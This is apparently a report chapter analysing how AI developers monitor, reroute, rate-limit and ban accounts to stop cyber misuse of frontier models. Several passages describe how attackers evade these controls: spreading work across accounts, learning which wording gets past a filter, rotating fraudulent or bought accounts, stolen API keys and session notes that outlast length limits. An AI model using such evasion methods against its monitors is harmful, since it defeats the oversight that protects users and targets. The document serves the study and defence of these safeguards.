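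A developer is much more likely to stop an attack when accounts help distinguish attackers from innocent users. If innocent requests come from established, recognisable accounts and attackers have to use new ones, the developer can stop nearly all single attempts while blocking less than 1 percent of innocent requests. Much of this advantage disappears when attackers can try again after a refusal. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend using evidence from outside the requests, such as payment records or verified credentials, and making new identities costly, since a ban achieves little if the attacker can open another account for free.

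### Storing the evidence

A monitor can compare today's request with last week's only if the developer or the customer has kept last week's records. Many business customers had contracts that forbade the developer from keeping them. Under zero data retention, the developer deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them, so it can check each interaction but cannot compare it with others later.

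Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data storage for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2. Older and less capable models keep their previous terms. The rule changed little for people with consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also expected the rule to pose a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

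By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, for example after an automated system flags it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Keeping records for thirty days is long enough to cover many attacks, though the French-speaking hacktivist's month-long campaign would have taken up the whole period. In a slower operation, records of the early steps would be deleted before the later steps took place, unless the activity had already been flagged. Keeping records longer would catch more of these operations, but it would also expose more of other users' work if somebody stole the records.

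What a monitor can link also depends on where data is stored. When customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored data stays in that cloud. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's cloud customers must let Amazon review their content to use Fable 5 or 5.1, but they don't have to let Amazon share it with Anthropic. An attacker with accounts on several clouds could therefore leave evidence with several companies, which would have to cooperate to link it.

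#### Customers who forbid storage

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that their own rules limit who may hold or read their data. Anthropic responded with a system in which customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems check a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. These systems send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything.

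Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn of 2026. Until it is ready, eligible organisations can use the Fable models for their own internal work without storage. Real-time classifiers still check their requests, but Anthropic gives up much of its ability to find attacks that span multiple sessions.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI keeps its promise of zero retention but acknowledges that its existing checks for customers with that protection judge each interaction separately. It previews a system called Private Safety Processing to look for patterns across interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but does not see the text unless the customer chooses to share it for an appeal.

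Software has to read the text somewhere, even if employees cannot. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, names some techniques that could make this trustworthy. One is confidential computing, in which a processor works on data in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. Another is remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software is running there.

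The two companies' systems are now fairly similar, and neither announcement explains whether the software can compare one customer's traffic with another's. If it can't, it may catch a thief who uses a bank's stolen keys in many sessions, but it will miss an attacker who spreads a task over accounts at several organisations. This may be an acceptable risk for large, well-known customers, since a bank is more likely to be the victim of such an attack than to carry one out. The exemption would be much harder to justify for a company that nobody has checked. Sending alerts only to the customer also fails if the customer is the attacker, who will ignore them.

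#### Storage in exchange for wider access

Security professionals who want looser safeguards usually have to accept data storage. Anthropic requires it for participants in its Cyber Verification Program. Organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models may use the program without storage, but only for internal work. A company that sells a defensive product built on the wider access must keep storage on.

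Retaining sessions makes sense when a developer relaxes its checks on individual requests, because it then depends more on noticing patterns afterwards, and a stolen account with relaxed checks would be unusually dangerous. But penetration testers' sessions can contain a client's unpatched flaws and working passwords, which the client may have forbidden them to share. A month of these sessions would also be valuable to a thief. Letting customers store the sessions themselves would solve part of this problem for large firms, but a tester who works alone is less likely to qualify.

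A developer could reduce the exposure by storing less. The 2025 benchmark's memory held at most 30 prompts per user, chosen because they looked suspicious. But distributed attacks consist largely of requests that seem innocent when they arrive, and these would be gone by the time another request made their purpose clear.

### Linking people who do similar work

Embeddings measure whether two people are doing similar things, but people who have never met often do similar work. Thirty students may do the same security exercise in one evening. After researchers disclosed the PHP flaws in October 2026, administrators around the world had reason to check their servers for the same two problems in the same week. Four students with scores of 0.35, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.45 would trigger a review, just like the four accounts in the earlier example.

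The reviewing model is instructed to treat repetition across sessions as evidence of a coordinated attack. That inference fails when sessions are similar because users are reacting to the same news or following the same textbook. The model may identify a class exercise and allow it, but if it doesn't, it refuses whoever sent the latest request. That user can't see the other sessions or explain them, and the developer can't show them without breaching other users' privacy.

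A developer can limit the damage by treating a cluster as a reason to look for a real connection between the accounts, such as a shared payment method or requests that alternate at regular intervals. It can also check whether one account's output appears in another's request, which would rarely happen between strangers. An attacker who combines the answers offline may leave none of these traces, so requiring a connection before acting would let some attacks through. The developer could still refuse a dangerous request based on the cluster alone, while keeping the other accounts' activity out of the user's permanent record.

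## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the response

The developer must decide how high a detector's score has to be to trigger a response, and what that response will be. Both decisions depend on how much harm it would do to mistakenly block an honest user or help an attacker.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, B the cost of blocking an honest user and H the cost of helping an attacker. Blocking is a mistake only if the user is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. Allowing the request is a mistake only if the user is an attacker, so its expected cost is pH. Blocking is the cheaper choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

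p > B / (B + H)

Suppose a wrongful block costs an honest user $10 in lost time, and helping an attacker leads to $990 of damage. The threshold is then 10/(10 + 990), or 1 percent. A developer that follows the rule will block a request with a 2 percent chance of being harmful, even though 98 of every 100 people who send such a request are honest.

H includes only the uplift, so if a free tool would have worked as well, H is close to zero and there is almost no case for blocking. B can also be much larger than $10. A block that delays a hospital's security team during a break-in may do as much damage as helping an attacker would. In that case B equals H, and the threshold is 50 percent.

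Milder responses usually justify lower thresholds. Suppose that a response costs an honest user b and prevents a share s of the harm. It is better than doing nothing when:

p > b / (b + sH)

Rerouting sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This might cost an honest user $2 and prevent 80 percent of the harm, so the threshold for rerouting is 2/(2 + 792), or about 0.25 percent. Refusing costs an honest user $8 more than rerouting and prevents the remaining $198 of harm, so it is better only when p exceeds 8/(8 + 198), or about 3.9 percent. With these figures, the developer should allow requests when p is below 0.25 percent, reroute them when it is between 0.25 and 3.9 percent, and refuse the rest.

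A mild response should not have a low threshold if it barely hinders attackers. If rerouting prevented only 10 percent of the harm, its threshold would be about 2 percent, higher than the 1 percent for refusal.

### Why most flags are wrong

The p in the rule is the chance of harm in real traffic. Because attackers are rare there, p can be far lower than a detector's score suggests. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000,000 daily sessions are malicious. Its detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.56 percent, the rate at which the Iris probe flagged ordinary coding sessions. The detector flags 90 malicious sessions and about 5,600 harmless ones, so only 1.6 percent of the flagged sessions are malicious.

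A second check can considerably raise the share of flags that are correct. If it keeps 95 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones, about 23 percent of the remaining flags are correct.

| Sessions | Malicious | Honest | Chance that a session is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first detector | 90 | 5,599 | 1.6% |
| Flagged, then cleared by the second check | 4.5 | 5,319 | 0.08% |
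| Flagged by both | 85.5 | 280 | 23% |

At the costs assumed above, a developer with only the first detector should reroute the flagged sessions, because 1.6 percent is between the two thresholds. With the second check, it should refuse the sessions that both detectors flag and allow those that the second check clears.

The improvement depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. The honest sessions that reach the second detector are those the first has already flagged, and these are harder to clear than ordinary ones. If the second detector cleared only half of them, 3 percent of the sessions still flagged would be attacks, and rerouting would again be the better response.

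The average across all flagged sessions can also look acceptable when the threshold is badly placed. Suppose the developer makes the first detector more sensitive, and it flags one more attacker and 1,000 more honest users. The share of correct flags falls only from 1.6 to 1.4 percent, which still seems to justify rerouting. But only 0.1 percent of the newly flagged sessions come from attackers, so the developer should not have rerouted them.

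OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that in a deliberately difficult test, the second stage of the company's monitor caught 88.8 percent of the risky replies, but only 24.1 percent of the replies it flagged were risky. OpenAI chose to catch more misuse and accept more false alarms. It acknowledges that the false alarms add to reviewers' work and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

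If each flag in the example took a person ten minutes to review, using the first detector alone would require about 950 hours of review a day, or roughly 120 full-time reviewers. After the second check, eight people could review the remaining flags.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers miss fewer harmful ones. The margin covers much of the low-risk dual-use category and some benign work.

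Blocking a margin of harmless requests also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if the margin is wide, that behaviour may well be a harmless one. According to Anthropic, the bypass that Amazon's researchers found, which led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, unlocked only requests within this margin.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected the false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. Under the threshold rule, a stronger model justifies a larger margin because a missed attack could do more damage, which raises H and lowers the threshold. Rerouting also makes false positives less disruptive for honest users, who still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

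Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's launch estimate that this fallback would occur in under 5 percent of sessions, counting biology and chemistry as well as security. A service with a million sessions a day could therefore have up to 50,000 fallbacks daily, and security professionals would encounter a disproportionately large share of the cyber ones.

A developer can narrow the margin later, as Anthropic did in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the rules behind the classifier with expert advice and retrained it on newly produced data. In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent.

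Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let more harmful requests through. Retraining can reduce both unnecessary fallbacks and missed harmful requests if the classifier learns to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 85 percent reduction came from letting more harmful requests through.

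Security users have not had a comparable improvement. Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, says they should expect high fallback rates even though the models can help with routine security tasks. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says the model refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models, and recommends that developers write software that treats a refusal as a normal outcome.

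Anthropic's billing policy also suggests that false positives are still common in cybersecurity. The company charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model answers, because some attackers send huge numbers of requests to test the safeguards. It charges only in the categories with the fewest false positives, which in September 2026 included biology but not cybersecurity.

### Choosing among the responses

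Besides refusing or rerouting a request, a developer can hold the answer while running another check, warn the user, ask a person to review the session, or restrict the account.

| Response | Cost to an honest user | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Gets no answer and may be left with half-finished work | Reword the request or use another model |
| Reroute it | Gets a weaker answer | Use whatever the weaker model can and will do |
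| Hold the answer for another check | Waits | Continue if the second check also misses the attack |
| Warn the user | Is interrupted and may worry about losing the account | Continue more carefully |
| Have a person review the session | Loses some privacy | Finish before the reviewer reaches the case |
| Restrict the account | Loses help with unrelated work too | Open another account |

Holding the answer until the second check finishes works well in the base-rate example, because that check clears about 95 percent of the honest users whom the first detector flags, and they wait only briefly. Human review is too slow to stop an agent that finishes an attack in an hour, and is more useful for deciding what to do about the account afterwards.

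The case for restricting an account is strongest when the account has several flags. In the example, an attacker's session is about 160 times as likely to trigger a flag as an honest user's. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, an account with one flag has a 1.6 percent chance of being an attacker's. A second flag in another session would raise that chance to 72 percent, but only if an honest user's flags were independent across sessions.

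Repeated flags on a security professional's account are not independent. A penetration tester whose work sets off the detector one day will probably set it off again the next, because she is doing the same job. The second flag adds little evidence of misuse, and a developer that treats it as independent will restrict the people who do the most security work. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that enforcement against whole accounts is "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and that its monitor would probably flag valuable work. It gave this as a reason for offering verified access from the first day.

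### How OpenAI's response has changed

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex that month as the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. A fast classifier identified conversations about security, and a second model rated their risk. The system sent some of the high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. Affected users could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity.

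OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety*, its guide for Codex users, that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. This would help honest users because one suspicious request would no longer affect their other work. But checking only individual requests would miss the pattern of use across them, which is the best evidence against an attacker who splits up a task.

OpenAI has carried out only part of the plan. With GPT-5.6, it began pausing suspicious answers for another automated check. If an answer passed, it continued; otherwise, the user saw a message that the content could not be shown. While waiting, users could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user.

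If an account had made many recent risky requests, OpenAI ran the extra check on everything the account sent to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including work unrelated to security or biology. These account-wide checks were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them. OpenAI's current help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still describes holding the answer but no longer mentions Luna or the account-wide checks.

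Account-level measures remain elsewhere, including GPT-6 Astra's stricter refusals for flagged users. OpenAI can also temporarily revoke access to its API, which connects customers' own software to the models, when suspicious activity passes a threshold. It may cut off the whole organisation if the customer has not labelled its traffic with a separate identifier for each end user. If the customer has done so, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A company with 500 staff therefore has a strong reason to add identifiers before any employee starts a penetration test.

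Some products also still reroute requests. A troubleshooting guide for approved security users, which OpenAI updated in late 2026, lists messages that appear when a request is blocked, slowed or rerouted, and warns that users can still see them after approval.

### Anthropic's fallback

Anthropic has kept rerouting as its main response. When the classifiers flag a cyber request to Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, the system runs it again on Opus 4.8. Flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Cyber requests probably don't go there because Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and 5.5 also send requests for exploits, searches of binaries and penetration testing to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8's safeguards also block the request, the user has to reword it or apply for verified access.

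One test gives an idea of how much an honest user loses when a weaker model answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results on Agents' Last Exam, a set of agent tasks. Claude Code passed 22.8 percent of the tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6 percent of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate was 22.0 percent, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15 percent of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap is only a rough measure. Still, it suggests that an honest user is much better off with a fallback than with a refusal.

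One false positive can affect many innocent steps that follow it, because the switch to the weaker model lasts beyond the flagged request. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Even then, the flagged text is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. On the API, later requests in that conversation go straight to the weaker model for about an hour after a fallback, so the customer doesn't pay for repeated refusals.

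The user may not have written the text that caused the fallback. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. An agent asked to update a web server might lose access to Fable 5 because it opened a security bulletin about the software. A developer has to check such material because attackers can hide requests in it, but it is weaker evidence of the user's intentions than a typed request.

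### Telling the user

A user who doesn't know about a fallback may draw the wrong conclusion from the answer. Suppose an administrator asks a strong model to search her company's code for flaws, and the system gives the job to a weaker model without telling her. If the weaker model finds nothing, she may decide that the code is safe. She also can't appeal the switch, because she doesn't know it happened.

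The argument for secrecy is that attackers can learn from a visible block that their wording failed, then keep changing it until it works. Anthropic initially hid a safeguard that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. Open-source researchers and AI safety specialists objected. The company made the safeguard visible within days of the launch, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff."

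In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it would have to accept more false positives to keep them robust. This follows from the threshold rule, because the developer needs a wider margin around a boundary that attackers can learn.

Secrecy probably protects less than it seems to, since a persistent attacker can compare answers and notice when their quality drops. Honest users rarely have a reason to make that comparison. A developer can reasonably monitor in the background without notifying users, but it should tell them when it has changed or replaced an answer. It can give the general reason without identifying the words that triggered the classifier.

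Both companies now do roughly this. Anthropic displays a notice, labels the answer with the model that wrote it, and lets users choose to pause instead of switching models. Its API also returns the policy area, such as cyber. OpenAI was less consistent at first when it rerouted requests in February. API logs showed which model had responded, but only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a message. OpenAI promised to add one to its other products within days.

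The wording of the notice matters too. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a block he encountered as a security researcher using Claude Code in April 2026. The message said that his request appeared to violate Anthropic's Usage Policy. In the base-rate example, that accusation would be wrong for more than 98 percent of the people who saw it after the first detector's flag. OpenAI's help page is more careful. It says that a notice does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules. Helton's message did link to the application for verified access and name an older model he could use.

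### Blocks in the middle of a task

When a chatbot refuses a question, the user loses one answer, but a coding agent may already have changed files, moved data or switched off a service when the system stops it. Suppose an agent is replacing a leaked password in twenty programs and a classifier stops it after the twelfth. The other eight still have the old password and may no longer work. The harm from a wrongful block, B, is much greater at that point than before the first change.

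Long tasks also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 18 percent of harmless tasks that have 200 steps. The errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower that share, but the people who do those tasks would face frequent interruptions. Agents can therefore often fail to finish even when the false-positive rate for single requests is very low.

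The customer's software setup determines what happens to the unfinished step. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that a refusal can arrive after the model has written part of its answer. API customers have to turn on fallback to a weaker model themselves, and without it, the software should discard the partial answer. With fallback on, if the software receives answers as they appear, the weaker model may continue from the text already written, but it doesn't receive the first model's reasoning or unfinished tool calls. If the software waits for complete answers, the weaker model starts that answer again.

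None of this undoes commands the agent has already run. Anthropic's API returns a refusal as a normal response instead of an error, so a customer's program that checks only for errors could treat an empty answer as a completed step and go on to the next.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks with no obvious connection to security. One check looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the system may prompt the user to review the action before the agent continues. On the API, the task stops instead, presumably because there may be nobody available to review it.

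When a flag is doubtful, pausing the agent and preserving its work is usually the better response, because it stops the next action and gives the user a chance to recover. But asking the user to approve the action works well only against the agent's own mistakes. An attacker would approve it, so a misuse check needs a second detector or a reviewer from outside the conversation. Developers can also reduce the damage by examining the plan before the agent changes anything. They would still need later checks, because an attacker can present an innocent plan and then depart from it.

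### Appeals

An honest user can contest a single block, but usually not in time to complete the task. Anthropic accepts reports through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps and an appeal form for API requests. It uses the reports to tune the classifiers. OpenAI has a similar button, and warned GPT-5.6 users that pressing it would not immediately remove the extra checks on their accounts.

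OpenAI asks users whose requests are repeatedly blocked to send its support staff the exact message, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task, without passwords or confidential material. Leaving out confidential material protects a penetration tester's client, but it can remove the details that would show the work was legitimate.

Account restrictions have separate appeal procedures. If OpenAI limits an API customer's access, the customer can ask support to restore it before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI also includes an appeal link in its warning emails to account holders. Anthropic has an appeal form for people it has banned, though its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* has carried a notice that replies were taking longer than normal. A week without access may be a nuisance to a hobbyist, but some penetration tests take less than a week, so a tester could be without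 access for the whole test.

Since appeals are slow, most users will probably edit the request and try again. OpenAI advises narrowing the request, focusing on the defensive purpose and leaving out unnecessary exploit details. Anthropic says that editing the previous message often helps. But under the GPT-5.6 rules, further risky requests could prolong the checks on an account, so an honest user who followed OpenAI's advice might have faced longer delays.

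## Rate limits, spending caps and account bans

An agent can keep working before a reviewer looks at its session. Rate limits restrict how much it can do in that time, and a ban afterwards stops the account from doing more.

### What a developer can limit

| Limit | What it restricts | How an attacker can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | The speed of the agent's loop | Ask for more work in each request |
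| Tokens per minute | How much the model reads and writes | Give the bulk reading to another model |
| Parallel agents | How many targets the agents can attack at once | Run the rest from other accounts |
| Run time | The length of one session | Save notes and continue in a new session |
| Spending | Total use in a month | Use several accounts or a stolen key |
| New accounts | How many allowances one person can collect | Buy accounts or use false identities |

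A limit on session length is easy to get around. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session could resume where the last had stopped. The group also had a lead agent divide work among many others running in parallel, so a cap on parallel agents would have slowed it more than a cap on session length.

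### How a token bucket works

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. The "tokens" here are permits, and have nothing to do with the word fragments that models read. The bucket holds at most C permits, and the system adds r permits an hour until it is full. Each action uses one permit, and an agent that finds the bucket empty has to wait. An account that starts with a full bucket can therefore take at most this many actions in t hours:

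C + rt

The capacity C limits how many actions an account can take at once, and the refill rate r limits the pace it can sustain. With a capacity of 200 and a refill rate of 100 an hour, an agent can take 200 actions at once but at most 2,600 in a day.

A cap that resets at a fixed time allows more spending in a short period around the reset. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for API customers, says that the company limits requests with token buckets, which refill continuously, but resets monthly spending caps on the first day of each month. A customer with a $500 cap could spend $500 on the last day of one month and another $500 the next day.

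### What a limit buys while a review is pending

Suppose an agent takes 1,200 actions an hour, and a reviewer reaches the case six hours after the session starts. Without a limit, the agent has completed 7,200 actions by then, compared with at most 200 + 6 × 100 = 800 with the bucket above. To keep the total to 800 without the bucket, the developer would have to finish the review within 40 minutes of the session's start.

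The limit also delays the attack. In Fagerland's case, a typical break-in came after 23 hours of probing. If that probing took 1,200 actions an hour, or 27,600 in total, the limit would stretch it to more than eleven days. In that time, someone might notice the attack, or the website's owner might install a patch.

But ten accounts under the same cap can take 8,000 actions in six hours, more than the single agent could take without a cap. The limit then achieves nothing unless the developer can link the accounts or make new ones hard to open.

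Limits also don't help much when a few actions do most of the harm. An agent may need only one command to copy a database, and only a dozen steps to reach the database if it already has a working password. Limits work best against attacks that depend on volume, such as trying thousands of passwords or probing hundreds of websites.

### The limits that developers publish

Anthropic sets its standard limits by usage tier, and an organisation moves up automatically as it uses the API. These are the limits for the Fable 5 models:

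| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Uncached input tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4,000,000 |

The request limits are far too high to hinder most attackers. If each action takes one request, the agent in the example makes 20 requests a minute, which is 0.5% of the lowest limit here. Even GTG-1002's peak rate would probably have been within the limits, since five requests per second is only 300 a minute.

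The spending cap could matter more. The hacker Fagerland watched would have needed ten Start-tier accounts, or one Scale-tier account, to spend the whole estimated $5,000 on Anthropic's API in a single month.

OpenAI's guide to rate limits lists caps on requests and tokens per minute and per day, and an account must stop when it reaches any of them. The caps apply to an organisation or a project rather than to each user. Which of the three paid tiers an organisation is in depends on how much credit it has bought. OpenAI also restricts how quickly traffic can grow. Its rule of thumb is that a customer already sending a million input tokens a minute should increase that by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes.

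Most of these limits seem designed to ration computing power. OpenAI says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its servers, but its example of abuse is someone flooding the API to disrupt the service. Anthropic cites both misuse and capacity. Its clearest measure against misuse is a separate Evaluation tier, where new organisations may start with lower limits while they build up a history. Anthropic says this is part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

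Neither guide reports how much misuse the limits have prevented. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, treats rate limiting as a governance tool, but its entries for Anthropic and OpenAI describe the same kinds of quota on requests, tokens and queued jobs. The argument that rate limits defend against hacking therefore relies mainly on arithmetic like that above, and the published limits are much looser than those in the example.

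### How many attempts succeed before a ban

Suppose that a detector flags each harmful attempt with probability d, that the first flag blocks the attempt and immediately bans the account, and that an unflagged attempt succeeds with probability s. On average, an attacker makes (1 − d)/d unflagged attempts before the first flag, so the expected number of successes before a ban is:

s(1 − d)/d

If a detector flags 5 percent of attempts and half of the unflagged ones succeed, an attacker who is banned at the first flag makes 19 unflagged attempts on average, and 9.5 of them succeed. If the detector flags 20 percent, the average falls to 2 successes. A detector that misses four attempts in five can therefore still limit a persistent attacker if the ban lasts.

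Banning accounts does much less against an attacker who needs only one success. If the detector flags 20 percent of attempts, the attacker still has about a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once before the ban. If it flags 90 percent, the chance is about 5 percent.

Few developers would want to ban an account after a single flag, because honest users trigger flags too. The Iris probe flagged 0.56 percent of ordinary coding sessions. At that rate, a programmer with 20 sessions a week would lose her account after about nine weeks on average. Requiring three flags would extend that to about 27 weeks but triple the attacker's expected successes, from 2 to 6 with the 20 percent detector.

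#### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being flagged, regardless of earlier attempts. Real attackers learn which wording gets through and reuse it, so d falls after the first success. In Sun and colleagues' study, an attacker that learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for one that kept to a fixed plan.

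Attackers also differ in skill, so putting the average detection rate into the formula can underestimate the number of successes. Suppose the detector flags 35 percent of the attempts by half of the attackers and 5 percent of those by the other half. The average is still 20 percent, for which the formula gives 2 expected successes. But the expected number is about 0.9 for the first group and 9.5 for the second, which averages to 5.2.

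The formula can also overestimate the attacker's successes. If a stateful monitor becomes stricter as related requests accumulate, d rises with each attempt.

A delay between the flag and the ban allows more successes. If a person has to confirm each ban and this takes six hours, the agent in the earlier example could perform another 7,200 actions without a rate limit, or 800 with one. Bans that wait for human review therefore work much better when combined with a temporary rate limit.

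#### Counting a ban as lost time

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure how much time an attacker loses to a ban. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some threshold. In their hypothetical one, a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests is suspended, then warned, then banned, and identity checks make it hard to open another account.

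To test such a system, the developer pays a red team to get harmful answers out of the model. The developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time, but doesn't actually ban them, because they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would vary more. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

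The risk model then adds the time spent evading safeguards to the time the project would have taken anyway. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and could get ten a day from an unprotected AI model. If the safeguards lead to ten bans and each new account takes two days to obtain, the project takes 30 days instead of ten. In the risk model, the attacker has the same chance of success after 30 days as after ten days with an unprotected AI model, and some attackers will give up before then.

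The same method can estimate how quickly a developer has to respond when safeguards fail. In one simulation, a jailbreak that works on every question suddenly becomes available, and the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold. A developer that fixes such problems within a month would be fast enough.

That result depends heavily on the kind of attack. The model covers novices with less than $30,000 who need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm, and its parameters are only illustrative. If an agent breaks into a website in a day, the developer doesn't have a month to respond. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem. For hacking, the most useful part of their method is probably the separate test of how long it takes to replace a banned account.

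### Replacing a banned account

The best evidence on how attackers replace accounts comes not from hackers but from companies that trained their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. They needed a very large number of answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Companies that resell access without permission supplied many of them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

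A later campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged around 850 exchanges a day, or fewer than one a minute, so a per-account rate limit would hardly have affected the campaign. It relied on two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them together.

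Hackers need far fewer answers and therefore far fewer accounts, but they can buy from the same resellers. Free tools also make it easier to switch between accounts. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 513 open-source projects that turn the free allowances of AI products into an API for other software. Of these projects, 93 percent dated from 2026. The researchers traced 1,588 routes from the projects to AI services and found code for selecting or rotating accounts on 304 of them. Of the 62 services whose terms they could examine, 35 restrict using several accounts or repeatedly claiming free allowances. The study examined code rather than traffic, so it does not measure how often people break these rules or whether they use the access for hacking.

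#### Making new accounts costly

An identity check can make getting a new account harder than getting a new email address. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for a physical government ID and a selfie before it grants access to certain models or features, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. People who fail the check keep the access they already had. The check therefore limits access to the restricted models and features but does not stop a banned user from opening an ordinary account.

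Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* quotes the company as saying the checks help it prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. Some users worried about what would happen to their documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them.

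Criminals already know how to defeat identity checks on other services. The Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies also automated the opening of accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity check, and stored the accounts for later use. In a separate scheme, it tricked people into completing a genuine check and then took over the verified session. Identity checks make accounts more expensive to obtain, but a well-funded attacker can still afford them.

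Attackers who steal an API key don't need to open an account. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Tiers that rise with an account's history make such thefts more rewarding, because an established customer's key comes with high limits. Customers can reduce the damage by setting lower caps. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* describes hard spending limits for an organisation or a single project, which block further requests once reached.

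#### What the ban figures reveal

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports that the company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. In that last period, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals.

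The figures give little indication of how many bans were for hacking, because Anthropic does not break them down by reason. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its terms or for being opened from an unsupported country, and the fraudulent pools probably account for many of the rest. The 832 accounts studied by Guru and colleagues are only a subset of those banned over roughly a year. Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025.

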